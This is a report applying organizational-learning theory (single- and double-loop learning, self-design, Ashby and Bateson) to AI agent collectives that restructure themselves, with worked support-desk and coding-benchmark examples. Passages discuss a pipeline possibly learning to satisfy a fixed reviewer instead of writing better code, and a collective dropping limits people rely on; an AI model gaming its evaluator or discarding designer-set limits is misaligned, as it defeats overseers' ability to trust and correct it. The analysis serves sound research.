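# Double-loop learning and organizational self-design as models for AI collectives that restructure themselves

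## The question and the ideas behind it

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön developed the distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning in organizations in the 1970s. An organization learns in a single loop when it corrects an error by changing what it does or how it arranges its work. It learns in a double loop when it also changes the goals or norms that made the result count as an error. Also in the 1970s, other researchers described organizational self-design, in which an organization redesigns its own structure while it continues to operate. Both ideas were about human organizations. In the 2020s, engineers began to build groups of AI agents that change their own division of labour, instructions and code, and some of these engineers took their terms from management theory.

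### Agents and collectives

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. On its own, it answers a prompt and stops. An agent runs the model in a loop. In the loop described in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its available tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. Software around the model turns its output into actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and feeds the results back in. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the scaffold. It includes the prompts (the model's standing instructions), the memory, the tools and the control logic. An agent can improve through changes to either the model or the scaffold. Retraining the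 model is slower and has longer-lasting effects than editing the scaffold, which is usually quick and easy to undo.

An AI collective is a set of agents, usually built on language models, that work on shared tasks under some division of labour. Unlike agents that merely run side by side, agents in a collective can affect one another's behaviour, whether through a message, a call from one program to another or a file that both can edit. They can all be instances of one specification, each with its own context. Such collectives were still uncommon in business in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that few organizations deliberately connected their agents. Coding was an exception, as commercial coding agents already started worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

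A collective's structure consists of its roles, its topology (who communicates with whom) and its decision rights. A small coding collective might have a planner, a programmer and a reviewer. The reviewer might see the programmer's changes but not the plan, and might have the power to block those changes. A collective restructures itself when it alters any of this, for instance by adding a second reviewer or letting the programmer question the planner. It can also rewrite individual agents' instructions or the code that passes work between agents.

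These changes can happen during a task or between tasks. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes OneManCompany, a system modelled on a firm. It can recruit a missing specialist during a project, and after the project it turns the lessons into operating procedures for later ones.

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, give the process a compact notation. An agent system Π has four components: an architecture Γ, which fixes the flow of control and the pattern of collaboration; the underlying models ψ; their context C, meaning prompts and memory; and their tools W. A self-evolving strategy f takes the current system, the record τ of what it did and the feedback r that it received, and returns a new system:

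f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

Any of the four components may differ in Π′. To count as self-evolution, the change must come from the system's own experience and persist. An agent that follows a new instruction once and then reverts has not evolved in this sense.

### The thermostat

Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, explained single-loop and double-loop learning with a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. When the room cools below 68, the thermostat turns on the heat. This is single-loop learning, because the device corrects the gap between the actual temperature and the setting without examining whether the setting is right. It will hold 68 even if the room is empty or fuel has doubled in price. Double-loop learning would require a thermostat that could also examine whether 68 is the right setting.

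The setting is an example of a governing variable, which is a goal, value, norm or acceptable range by which an actor judges outcomes. An engineer could greatly improve the heating system without changing the setting, by putting a sensor in every room, replacing the furnace and adding software that predicts when the sun will warm the south wall. The new system would keep the temperature closer to the 68 degrees that somebody once chose, and at lower cost.

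Argyris thought that the vast majority of learning in organizations is single-loop, because its purpose is to get the job done within existing policy. He also described a reorganization at a large newspaper whose top managers had competitive, win-lose relationships. Most of them believed that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would reduce the rivalry. Argyris doubted this but helped them find technical advice. A year after the change, some errors had gone, but the more difficult ones had moved into the new financial system, which hid them and made them harder to raise. The account is Argyris's own, and he had predicted the result, so it is weak evidence about newspapers or firms in general. It does show that an organization can change its structure and remove real errors without changing the norms behind its worst ones.

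### Organizational design and self-design

Organizational design research studies how to divide a large task among people or units and how to coordinate the parts. Burton and Obel (2018), in *The science of organizational design*, summarize the subject as "who does what when". A firm can split itself by function, with one department for engineering and another for sales, or by type of customer. Each choice limits how managers can then coordinate the units. The field assumes that no single form is best for every organization. A good design depends on circumstances such as how uncertain and interdependent the tasks are, because uncertainty and interdependence both increase the information that people have to exchange. *OrgAgent* (2026), which arranges language-model agents like a company, points out that this literature deals mainly with human organizations and does not explain how to structure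 a group of such agents within a task.

Much design work assumes that an outside expert will study the organization, draw up a better structure and install it. Hedberg, Nystrom and Starbuck (1976) argued in *Camping on Seesaws* that the organization changes while the expert is still planning, and that its members often begin to undo the new design once the expert leaves. They proposed that the people who do the work should take the main responsibility for inventing new methods, with outside designers acting only as catalysts. Members would define their own problems, and would evaluate and revise the way they generate solutions. Self-design thus gives members the power to reorganize, but not necessarily the power to reset the organization's goals, and the same holds for a collective of AI agents.

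### Benchmarks and evaluators

An evaluator is the test, judge model or scoring rule used to decide which version of a system counts as better. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, asks a system to repair reported faults in real software projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a repair resolves the issue if the tests that failed because of the fault now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. The second condition guards against repairs that break something else.

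Suppose a team of three coding agents resolves 40 issues out of 100. The team then splits the planning role in two, gives the reviewer an earlier look at the code, and resolves 50. The tests are the evaluator, and the 100 issues and the counting rule are the benchmark. The team's structure and score have changed, but the tests still define a resolved issue in the same way.

*Admitted Is Not Effective* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2026), a study from Lund University, comes close to this example. It describes a coding pipeline with four stages: planning, implementation, review and fixing. After every ten pull requests (proposed changes to a code base), a separate agent looked back over the work and proposed edits to the rules that guide three of the stages. Another component, the notary, checked the evidence cited for each edit, then accepted or rejected the edit. The reviewing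 agent's instructions never changed, and hidden tests outside the pipeline determined whether each issue was resolved.

The notary admitted 55 of 89 proposals. About two thirds of the rules that the pipeline had learned by the end were instructions to "verify" something, and others recorded local habits, such as a preferred way to open files in one project. The researchers then compared the original and final rules on issues that the pipeline had not seen. It resolved the issue in 62 of 240 runs with the original rules and in 56 with the final ones, a difference well within chance. The loop failed to improve the pipeline partly because it had little to learn from, as the reviewer made fewer than one comment for every two pull requests. The experiment covered one modest open model and two software projects, so it is weak evidence about whether other collectives can improve in this way. The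 loop could change how the pipeline planned, wrote and fixed code, but not the reviewer or the tests, so even a large improvement would have been single-loop learning.

### The central question

When a collective reorganizes itself and scores higher, has it revised what it is trying to do, or only how it does it?

The standard formal description of such systems points to the second answer. Gao and colleagues define the aim of self-evolution as finding the strategy f that maximizes the sum of U(Π, T) over a series of tasks T, where U is a utility function that scores the system on each task. The strategy f rewrites four components, and U is not one of them. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), an experiment with agents that organize themselves, has the same form. Roles and topology change from step to step, while the objective is a weighted sum that rewards solution quality and relevance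 to the mission and penalizes time, cost and risk. The maximization varies the coordination decisions but not the weights.

This does not settle the question for every system, because designers can build a collective that also changes its evaluator. Gao and colleagues stress that evaluation and agents should develop together. But if the evaluator changes, something has to decide whether the new one is better than the old one, and the same question then applies to whatever makes that decision.

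A system's name does not settle whether it does double-loop learning. *Evolving and Executing Research Plans via Double-Loop Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) takes the term "double-loop" from Argyris. Its "professor" agents revise research plans, and its "doctoral student" agents carry them out. The plan is a goal for the students, but for the collective it is a means of solving a research problem that neither loop revises.

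The answer bears first on whether a collective has ends of its own. Yu and colleagues define an AI organization as "a self-governing system", and OneManCompany has human resources and operations agents, performance reviews and dismissal procedures. But a human chief executive creates the company and approves its recruits. If every reorganization serves a measure that a person chose, the ends belong to that person, however much the collective resembles a firm. A claim that the collective has its own ends would need evidence that its own processes can set or replace its governing variables.

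It also bears on whether a collective can detect that its designers gave it the wrong target, and in coding the targets are often wrong. *SWE-Proof* (2026) took repairs that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified and, for 26.8% of them, found inputs on which they behaved differently from the correct repair. *SWE-Gate* (2026) added tests for the constraints that a code review would impose. Of 644 repairs that passed the ordinary tests, 221 failed the added ones. Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of problems that models often failed, covering a little over a quarter of the benchmark, and at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests with this fault. A collective that only looks for better means to a higher score would treat a wrongly accepted repair as a success and a wrongly rejected one as a failure, and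 would reorganize itself accordingly. In the case of SWE-bench Verified, people at OpenAI, not an AI collective, examined the benchmark and stopped using it.

Some designs deliberately give that job to people. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) proposes a model in which an inner loop of agents and tests provisionally treats the specification as correct. When failures persist through repeated attempts, the problem passes to an outer loop, in which a human can revise the specification. Persistent failure helps reveal tests that are too strict, but tests that are too lenient produce no failures, so the error comes to light only if someone watches how the finished software behaves. This is one reason the outer loop includes such observation. Agents and people together can therefore learn in a double loop, even though the agents alone cannot.

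The answer also affects how far people can rely on the limits they set. Anyone who lets a collective rewrite itself has to set an editable boundary between what the system may change and what its designers keep fixed. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues froze the reviewer's instructions, hid them from the other agents and automatically rejected any new rule that repeated six consecutive words from them. Without that check, the pipeline might have learned to satisfy the reviewer instead of writing better code. The precaution makes sense for a system that searches for better means, because such a search can exploit any weakness in a fixed measure. The problem would be different for a collective that could revise its governing variables, since it might correct a bad target but could also drop a good one, or a limit that people were counting on. A frozen reviewer would protect that target or limit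 only as long as the collective could not replace the reviewer.

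## How single-loop and double-loop learning work

To explain why people so rarely use double-loop learning, Argyris and Schön started with individuals. They set out their explanation in *Theory in Practice* (1974), Argyris developed it in articles of 1976 and 1977, and the two extended it to organizations in *Organizational Learning* (1978). They restated and defended the theory in *Organizational Learning II* (1996).

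### From governing variables to consequences

The basic unit is a theory of action, which has the form "If you intend to produce consequence C in situation S, then do A." Each rule depends on values that make C seem desirable and assumptions that make it plausible that A will produce C. For instance, a company that values a high return on investment might keep introducing new technologies because it assumes its returns depend on them.

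*Chris Argyris*, a profile on the education website infed, summarizes the 1974 version as a chain from governing variables to action strategies to consequences. Action strategies are what people do to keep their governing variables within acceptable limits. Consequences are the results, intended or unintended, for the people acting and for others. One action can affect several governing variables, so people often have to trade one variable off against another.

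Suppose the manager of a help desk wants every call to last less than six minutes, expecting this to shorten the queues. Staff hurry and calls get shorter, but the queues grow because customers keep calling back about the same problem. Argyris and Schön call this an error, meaning any mismatch between outcome and expectation. An error can be welcome, as with the mould that led Alexander Fleming to penicillin.

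The first feedback loop runs from the consequences back to the action strategies. The manager might write better scripts or send difficult calls to specialists, while still aiming for six minutes. The second loop runs from the consequences back to the governing variables. The manager asks whether call length is worth limiting, and perhaps replaces the limit with a target for problems solved at the first attempt, which then leads to new strategies. The same error, in this case a growing queue, can lead to either kind of learning.

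In the 1996 book, revising an assumption counts as single-loop learning. If the manager discovers that calls are long because the customer database is slow, the diagnosis changes but the six-minute limit does not, so the learning is still single-loop. Auqui and Furlan (2023), in *Revitalizing double-loop learning in organizational contexts*, count beliefs and assumptions among the governing variables, so they could classify the same discovery as double-loop learning. Under that wider definition, a coding agent that gave up a false belief about a software library might also be engaged in double-loop learning. The narrower definition is more useful for asking whether an AI collective revises its goals, since agents correct beliefs of this kind all the time.

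### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

When people are asked how they would behave in some situation, they usually describe their espoused theory, the theory of action they subscribe to. Their theory-in-use governs what they do, and they are often unaware of the difference between the two. An observer has to infer a theory-in-use from behaviour. Several theories may fit the same behaviour, so Argyris and Schön treat each as a hypothesis to test against further observation.

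One of their methods was to ask managers to write up a difficult conversation in two columns, with the dialogue on the right and the manager's private thoughts on the left. One chief executive had been urging his subordinates to be forthright with their own staff because the firm was in serious financial trouble. In his write-up, he told a colleague he was sure they shared the same goals, but in the left-hand column he wrote that he feared they would not work cooperatively. He also thought the colleague was missing the most important point, and did not tell him so. The executive espoused candour, but his theory-in-use was to hide his criticism.

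People write these cases from memory, or even before the meeting takes place. Argyris and Schön claim only that the way someone constructs the conversation is enough to infer the theory-in-use it displays, not that the words are accurate. This leaves open how far the inference holds outside the written case.

Organizations have both kinds of theory too. Their charts, policies and job descriptions often contain espoused theories that do not match what their members do. Double-loop learning requires a change in the values of the theory-in-use, so a new mission statement is not enough. Similarly, if the agents in an AI collective add "put safety before speed" to their shared instructions, they have changed its espoused theory. Whether they have also changed its theory-in-use depends on what they do when a safe solution takes longer.

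### Model I and Model II

According to Argyris and Schön, almost everyone they studied followed much the same theory-in-use in embarrassing or threatening situations. They called it Model I, in which people try to control the situation unilaterally. Model II is the alternative they tried to teach. The table combines the summaries in the infed profile and in Auqui and Furlan.

| | Model I | Model II |
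|---|---|---|
| Governing variables | Achieve the purpose as one defines it oneself; win and do not lose; suppress negative feelings; be rational | Valid information; free and informed choice; internal commitment to the choice |
| Action strategies | Control the task and the surroundings alone; protect oneself and others without consulting them | Share control; plan the action together; make protection a joint task |
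| Effects on relationships | Defensiveness; little freedom of choice | Little defensiveness; much freedom of choice |
| Effects on learning | Less valid information; little public testing of ideas; single-loop learning | Public testing of ideas; double-loop learning as well as single-loop |

Model I obstructs the second loop by cutting off the information it needs. People who want to win treat their own view as obviously correct and discourage questions about it. Colleagues who doubt the goal have reason to keep quiet, because speaking up might embarrass someone or put them on the losing side. They can still report that a plan is behind schedule, since that does not challenge the goal. The person in charge therefore learns how to pursue the goal better but hears little about whether it is the right one. That person also has a reason not to ask, because admitting that the goal was wrong would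 count as losing.

When many members behave like this, they create what Argyris and Schön call an O-I learning system ("O" for organization), in which each person's caution gives the others reason to be cautious. This system also produces defensive routines, habits that spare people embarrassment and prevent learning. Under Model II, people still argue for their views, but they give the evidence behind their judgements and invite others to test them. This makes an objection to the goal more likely to reach someone who can change it.

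Argyris demonstrated the pattern at a Harvard seminar in 1993 with 37 financial executives, each of whom had written a two-column case. He gave them a list of comments from the private columns, including "He is clearly defensive" and "He will never change". The executives knew the comments were their own, yet they described the writers as opinionated, frustrated and bad at listening. When Argyris asked them to reflect on those descriptions, they noticed that these were also mostly negative judgements.

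The exercise shows how readily people make untested judgements about others, even when they have come to learn how to stop. It is weaker evidence that nearly everyone acts on the same theory-in-use, since Argyris ran the session and interpreted it himself. He and his associates also did most of the other research on the two models, according to the infed profile.

### A conflict between two norms

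*What Is an Organization That It May Learn?*, the opening chapter of Argyris and Schön's 1996 book, contains the book's clearest organizational example of double-loop learning. A chemical firm set up a research division because its managers wanted sales and earnings to grow and believed that new technology would achieve this. The division invented new technologies, but some of them did not fit the business. The firm made intermediate materials for other manufacturers. To exploit those inventions, it would have had to sell consumer products, with unfamiliar marketing and much shorter product lives.

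This clashed with another of the managers' norms, perhaps held only tacitly, that the business should be predictable. Making the research division more efficient would have made the problem worse, because each successful invention added to the uncertainty. To resolve it, the managers first had to recognize that two of their own norms were in conflict.

Such a conflict tends to appear as a dispute between people, with some managers championing research and others defending the familiar business. If the chief executive imposes a decision in favor of one side, or if the two sides reach a stalemate, the dispute ends for a time, but nobody has learned anything about the norms. Argyris and Schön reserve the word "learning" for settlements that result from inquiry, and they describe three ways inquiry might go.

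The managers might find a kind of research that promises enough growth within the existing business. This would be a single-loop solution to what had looked like a double-loop problem, because both norms, predictability and growth, would stay the same. They might instead work out how much predictability they would give up for a given amount of growth, and then lower the growth target or confine the disruption to one part of the firm. If they could not measure the two norms on a common scale, they would have to ask why they held them, including who needs which operations to be predictable, where the growth target came from, and what would happen if the firm pursued it by any means. These last two approaches can lead to new priorities or to a restatement of the norms themselves, which is double-loop learning.

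Designers of AI collectives often settle such conflicts in advance by fixing the weights in a score, as in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*. The agents may argue about which plan will score higher, but nothing prompts them to argue about the weights. Argyris and Schön's 1978 definition of double-loop learning includes setting "new priorities and weightings of norms", so a collective that examined and changed these weights would meet the definition, at least if the change affected what the agents did.

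The new norms would not necessarily be better. Argyris and Schön say that people may judge the results of double-loop learning undesirable, and that only a separate examination of the particular change can settle the matter. They claim only that without the second loop, nobody can address whether the existing norms are desirable.

### Ashby's second feedback

Argyris and Schön acknowledge in *Organizational Learning II* that they borrowed the distinction between the loops from *Design for a Brain*, by the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby wanted to explain how a machine or an animal could adapt to conditions nobody had prepared it for. He started from essential variables, such as body temperature, which must stay within certain limits for the animal to survive.

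An ultrastable system, in Ashby's terms, has two feedbacks. Through the first, it responds continuously to its surroundings. The second acts only when an essential variable leaves its limits, and it changes the parameters that determine how the system responds. In symbols, the state x of the system changes according to

dx/dt = f(x, p)

where p stands for the parameters. Let E be the set of states in which every essential variable is within its limits. As long as x remains in E, p stays the same. When x leaves E, p jumps to a new value, and it keeps jumping until the system settles down inside E. The system does not have to understand what went wrong, because it can simply try one value after another.

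Argyris and Schön compare Ashby's second feedback to a change in the thermostat's setting. The analogy omits the limits that define E, which stay fixed when the second feedback changes p. These limits trigger the search for new parameters and determine when it stops. If the temperature setting is one of the parameters, the system can revise it, but only to keep some other variable within fixed limits.

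An AI collective could work the same way. Suppose its agents aim to pass as many tests as possible, and they change this target whenever customer complaints exceed a fixed limit. They would be revising a goal, but the limit on complaints would still determine when they had to revise it and when they could stop. The chemical firm is different because its managers had no such fixed limit, and each norm gave them a reason to question the other.

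### Bateson and learning to learn

The other main source is the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who arranged learning in levels. At level zero, a response does not change with experience. In Learning I, the learner corrects errors by choosing differently from a given set of alternatives. Learning II is a change in the process of Learning I, for example in the set of alternatives or in how the learner divides experience into situations. Learning III is a change in the process of Learning II, and Bateson thought it rare and difficult.

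Bateson called second-order learning deutero-learning, or learning to learn. For instance, someone who memorizes many lists of words usually becomes faster at memorizing new ones, because they have learned something about learning lists as well as the words themselves. Bateson's levels do not match the two loops exactly, because people can become better at memorizing lists without asking whether the lists are worth knowing.

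Argyris and Schön applied the idea to what they call an organization's learning system. This system consists of the structures members use to inquire into problems, such as meetings, information systems, procedures and incentives. It also consists of the habits that make people more or less willing to use those structures. Organizational deutero-learning happens when members discover how this system works and change it.

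Argyris and Schön give the example of a chief executive who finds that an innovation needs 275 sign-offs. The excessive sign-offs are a first-order error, and removing most of them would correct it. The second-order error is that people knew about the requirement and did not question it. To investigate that error, the executive has to ask how long they have known and what stopped them from objecting. Argyris and Schön regard this as a kind of double-loop learning because it changes the values that govern how members inquire.

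They also describe learning to learn in a broader sense, as improving an organization's capacity for either loop. Many self-improving AI systems have a meta agent, which proposes changes to the other agents or to itself. If the meta agent finds a faster way to generate and test proposals, the system has become better at learning. But if it still selects proposals by the same score, the system has improved only its capacity for single-loop learning.

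Later writers, not Argyris and Schön, introduced the term "triple-loop learning". *The origins and conceptualizations of 'triple-loop' learning* (2012), by Paul Tosey, Max Visser and Mark Saunders, found that the term had several meanings. Some writers meant a level above double-loop learning, some meant deutero-learning, and others meant something like Bateson's Learning III. Calling an AI system "triple-loop" therefore tells readers little unless the writer states what the third loop changes.

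### When learning belongs to the organization

Some scholars, including Geoffrey Vickers, objected that "organizational learning" could mean only the learning of individuals who happen to work in an organization. Argyris and Schön replied that a group can act as a unit once it has rules for making collective decisions, authorizing individuals to act in its name and determining who is a member. A crowd of protesting students becomes an organization when it acquires such rules, even if nobody writes them down. Members can then investigate a problem on the organization's behalf.

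An organization does not automatically learn what its members find out. Social workers may know that their agency's categories, such as "dysfunctional families", miss important facts about the people they serve, while the agency keeps using those categories. In the 1950s an engineer secretly built the first prototype of the Sidewinder missile in a shed at a US naval research station. Argyris and Schön think this became organizational learning only when the navy discovered the project and formally adopted it.

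Learning counts as organizational only if it changes the organization's theory-in-use and is stored in members' shared picture of the organization or in artifacts that guide later action. *Organizational Learning II* names three kinds of artifact. Maps, such as organization charts and work flow diagrams, show how the parts fit together. Memories include files, databases and accounts. Programs, such as work plans, policies and guidelines, describe routines. If a discovery remains only in one employee's head, the organization can lose it when that employee leaves.

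An AI collective has close counterparts to an organization's maps, memories and programs. Its map is the configuration that lists the agents and determines which of them can communicate. Its memories are shared files, logs and databases of past work, and its programs are standing prompts, operating procedures and the code that passes tasks between agents. A lesson that exists only in one agent's context, the text it works from during a task, is like knowledge in one employee's head. It disappears with the context unless the agent or the surrounding software saves it where other agents will use it.

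Retraining has no such close parallel in a firm. If all the agents run on one model, updating it can change every agent at once, even if no shared document changes.

In either case, a stored rule counts as learning only if it changes what the agents do. The coding pipeline at Lund University added dozens of rules to its instructions without resolving more issues. An engineer could test a rule's effect by running the collective on the same tasks with and without it. An organization's theory-in-use can also outlast its members. The US Army replaces all its personnel in about fifty years, but it may keep the same approach to command, promotion and training. Similarly, the owner of a collective could replace every underlying model and find that the old prompts and routing code still produced much of the old behaviour.

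Critics of the 1978 book complained that its theory was really about individuals and their relationships. Argyris and Schön answered that a theory which treats a department or firm as a single actor cannot explain why organizational learning so often fails, because the causes lie in how members deal with one another. Their answer is reasonable, but it means they must show how individual learning becomes organizational learning. Auqui and Furlan found no study that traced this for double-loop learning.

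### The evidence

Raanan Lipshitz wrote in 2000 that Argyris and Schön's work was "frequently referenced but rarely followed or fully understood", and Auqui and Furlan quote this judgement with approval. Their review covers 128 studies from 1974 to 2021 and excludes publications by Argyris or Schön. They sorted the studies by whether each mainly aimed to define, measure or bring about double-loop learning.

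The 24 studies in the first group used different definitions. Fourteen required a change in both thinking and behaviour, as Argyris and Schön did, while eight required only a change in thinking and two required only a change in behaviour.

Measurement is a more serious problem. About 90% of the 45 studies in the second group relied mainly on questionnaires, interviews, reports or other texts, and more than half used only surveys. Argyris had argued that people who answer a questionnaire about their values will report their espoused theory. If he was right, most of these studies could not detect the change they were meant to detect. Auqui and Furlan single out one study in this group that relied mainly on observation. It found little evidence of double-loop learning in a company that had begun to report on its social and environmental performance.

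Engineers can observe an AI collective more easily than a human organization because they can record every message and action and rerun a task under different conditions. But an agent's explanation of its own behavior would still be more like a questionnaire answer than an observation.

In the 59 studies in the third group, researchers tried to produce double-loop learning or to explain what prevents it. Some reported success, for example with a coaching programme for leaders and a project in which managers tested their beliefs against a machine-learning model that forecast sales. But the review concludes that interventions seldom work. In one study, researchers classified 26 of 504 attempts by employees to improve their work as double-loop. A review of 35 papers on incident reporting in hospitals found evidence of only single-loop learning in 33 of them, such as direct improvements to clinical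 settings.

Argyris and Schön's evidence comes mostly from interventions. They observed and recorded people at work, showed them the gap between what they espoused and what they did, and helped them practise Model II. According to *Organizational Learning*, the aim was to help the client by strengthening the organization's capacity for inquiry. *Descriptive and normative research on organizational learning* (2001) distinguishes research into how organizations learn from research into how they could learn better. Argyris and Schön tried to do both. This gave them unusually detailed evidence of how people avoid difficult subjects, but they were also trying to bring about the results they recorded. Lipshitz noted that Argyris and Schön reported only partial successes and offered no step-by-step procedure for moving from Model I to Model II.

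The distinction between the two loops is a definition, so it does not depend on these results. The claim that Model I is nearly universal is empirical, and it relies heavily on work by the researchers who proposed it. The finding that organizations rarely engage in double-loop learning has broader support, but weak measurement makes it hard to say how rare it is.

Some of the interventions also seem to have failed less because people were defensive than because they lacked authority. Researchers adapted the Israeli Air Force's debriefing sessions for surgical teams, hoping that the teams would examine the assumptions behind their errors. The teams learned mostly in a single loop, and the researchers thought one of the main obstacles was that the procedure did not generally require them to report to hospital executives. In another study, project managers discussed their practices in role-playing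 exercises but changed little afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the exercises should have included leaders with the power to make significant changes. A collective of AI agents would be in a similar position if it could discuss a faulty evaluator but could not change it or reach the people who could.

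## Telling a change of goals from a change of means

The change log of a self-modifying AI collective might list new prompts, a second reviewer, a stricter pass mark and a rewritten scoring script. The first two are changes of means. The last two may be changes of goals, but the log alone is not enough to tell. Sorting such changes requires specifying which parts of the collective count as goals, and from whose point of view.

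### A notation for the two loops

Three things describe a collective at time t: its action rules A(t), its structure S(t) and its governing variables G(t). The action rules include the agents' prompts, procedures and code. Let o(t) be the record of what happened when the collective pursued G(t). In single-loop learning, the collective uses this record to change its rules, its structure or both:

(A(t+1), S(t+1)) = L(A(t), S(t), G(t), o(t)), while G(t+1) = G(t)

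In double-loop learning, a revision rule R changes the governing variables in the light of the same record:

G(t+1) = R(G(t), o(t)), where G(t+1) differs from G(t)

New action rules and a new structure usually follow. The notation is this report's own; Argyris and Schön define the two loops in words. R can stand for anything from a line of code to a year of argument among managers.

G(t) belongs to the collective's theory-in-use, so a goal that appears only in the shared prompt is not part of G(t). A change in G counts as learning only if it is a response to o(t). If a faulty summary deleted a goal from the agents' shared memory, they would pursue something different without having learned anything. The record also has to contain more than the score under G(t), because a score alone can show that the collective is missing its target but gives little indication that the target is wrong.

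Suppose a support desk run by AI agents receives 1,000 tickets a month. Its goal is to average no more than 10 minutes per ticket, but it averages 14. The agents divide the work among specialists and drop a final check that the solution worked. Average handling time falls to 9 minutes, while the share of tickets that customers reopen rises from 5% to 18%. The reorganization changed A and S but not G, so it is single-loop learning. If the desk records only handling times, the agents have no sign that anything has gone wrong.

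### Means and ends

The main difficulty is that most goals are also means. Herbert Simon made this point in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), and Simonsen's lecture notes, *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), quote the central passage. People pursue most ends for the sake of more distant ends, so goals form a hierarchy in which each level is an end for the levels below it and a means for the levels above. The support desk drops the final check to shorten handling time, shortens handling time so that customers wait less, and wants shorter waits so that customers renew their contracts.

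Suppose the desk now replaces its handling-time target with a target for tickets that stay closed. This is double-loop learning for the desk, because its standard for good work has changed, but single-loop learning for the company, because the desk has found a better means of keeping customers. Both descriptions are correct. The RAND economist Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, even wrote that there is no essential difference between means and ends in such a hierarchy.

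Argyris and Schön accept that the kind of learning can vary with the level of the organization. *Organizational learning II* describes large organizations as layers of groups, departments and divisions, each with its own theory-in-use. A new technology on one production line may change the values that guide work there without affecting the rest of the firm. Learning can also spread upwards. A bank might introduce just-in-time paper processing in one division simply to work faster, then find that it has to change the norms by which it evaluates and rewards production in every division.

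The distinction is still usable, but only for a specified system at a specified level. A whole collective revises its goals when it changes the standard that decides which version of the collective survives. As long as that standard stays the same, changes to individual agents' targets are changes of means. One way to check is to ask whether a new target would be dropped if it stopped serving the goal above it. If the company would drop the target for closed tickets as soon as renewals fell, the target is a means to renewals.

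Simon listed three limits of the hierarchy: it obscures the comparison between alternatives, it does not fully separate facts from values, and it leaves out time. The second limit matters most here. A 10-minute target combines the value that customers should not wait long with the factual belief that 10 minutes is enough for most problems. If the desk learns that a typical problem takes 12 minutes and raises the target, it may have corrected only the belief, which would be single-loop learning under Argyris and Schön's 1996 definition.

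Neglecting time matters because a change can begin as one kind of learning and become the other. Argyris and Schön describe managers who decentralize a firm to gain market share. While carrying out the plan, they find that it works only if people can disagree in public and take risks. The firm may have claimed to value both, but its members did not act on those values. An inquiry that began with a question about effectiveness can therefore end by changing the values people act on.

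### Four kinds of change

A goal such as "answer customers quickly" includes an intended result, a measure of that result, a level that counts as good enough, and a rule, perhaps unwritten, for revising the goal. A collective can change any of these four parts. The figures below show the support desk before and after its reorganization, assuming each reopened ticket needs exactly one more attempt of average length.

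| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per attempt | 14 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Tickets reopened, out of 1,000 | 50 | 180 |
| Tickets closed for good at the first attempt | 950 | 820 |
| Average time per ticket, including second attempts | 14.7 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

The smallest change to a goal is to its level, as when the desk tightens its target from 10 minutes to 8. In *Structuring the situation*, Greve (2023) separates a goal's dimension, which is what it is about, from its aspiration level, the performance below which an organization may start to look for alternatives. In a book chapter, Greve calls this level the borderline between perceived success and failure. A desk that takes 9 minutes has met the old target and can stop searching, but under the new one it has failed and has to look for further savings.

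A new level can still come from double-loop learning, depending on whether anyone examined the reasons for the old one. The thermostat's setting is a level, and so is the growth target that the chemical firm might lower after weighing growth against predictability.

The desk might instead change the measure to count all the time spent on a ticket, including second attempts. The reorganized desk then takes 10.6 minutes and misses its 10-minute target, although it is still faster than the old one. The aim is still to spend little time on each problem, and the new measure tracks that aim better. A better measure can partly undo the effect described in *Structuring the situation*, where a numeric measure tends to narrow people's attention from the goal they intended to the one they can count.

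Changes of measure are the hardest to classify. In a firm, managers may keep the intended goal in mind while they repair the measure, so the repair is single-loop learning. In an AI collective, the measure alone may determine which version survives, so a new measure would change what the collective pursues in practice. Whether the goal has changed depends on how the collective chose the new measure. If it chose the one that agreed best with a fixed set of human judgements, those judgements are the higher standard, and they did not change. The same question arises for every system whose evaluator can change.

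A change of content goes further than a change of measure. The desk might decide that its purpose is to solve problems for good, and that time comes second. By this standard the reorganization failed, because the number of tickets closed for good at the first attempt fell from 950 to 820. The desk therefore restores the old arrangement, which takes 4,080 more minutes a month, or about 31 minutes for each of the 130 additional tickets that stay closed. No measure of handling time, however accurate, would justify this. A practical test for telling the two kinds of change apart is whether the collective would still want the change if it could measure the old goal perfectly.

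Finally, the desk might change the revision rule. Suppose a manager used to reset the target every January using the previous year's figures. Under a new rule, any agent that sees the same ticket come back twice can call for a review that includes customers. The target may still be 10 minutes the next morning, so G has not yet changed. But R has changed, and evidence that the old procedure left out can now affect the target.

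Richard Cyert and James March described such layers of rules in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* in 1963, before Argyris and Schön named the two loops. In Cyert and March's account, an organization changes its behavior in response to short-run feedback according to fairly definite rules, changes those rules in response to longer-run feedback according to more general rules, and so on. A new revision rule does not guarantee double-loop learning. If the desk resets its target every month instead of every January, it adjusts the level more often but asks no new questions about it.

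### A goal that moves by formula

Cyert and March also gave an equation for how an organization's goal moves from one period to the next. Here G is the level of a single goal, E is the organization's own result and C is the result of comparable organizations:

G(t) = a1 G(t−1) + a2 E(t−1) + a3 C(t−1), where a1 + a2 + a3 = 1

The weights determine how strongly the new goal depends on the old goal, on experience and on comparison with others. Suppose the support desk aims for a customer satisfaction score of 90 but scores only 70, while similar desks score 80. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the new goal is

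G(t) = 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 80 = 54 + 21 + 8 = 83

If both results stay the same, the goal falls to 78.8 next period and about 76.3 the period after, then gradually approaches 72.5. The desk therefore ends up close to its goal without improving.

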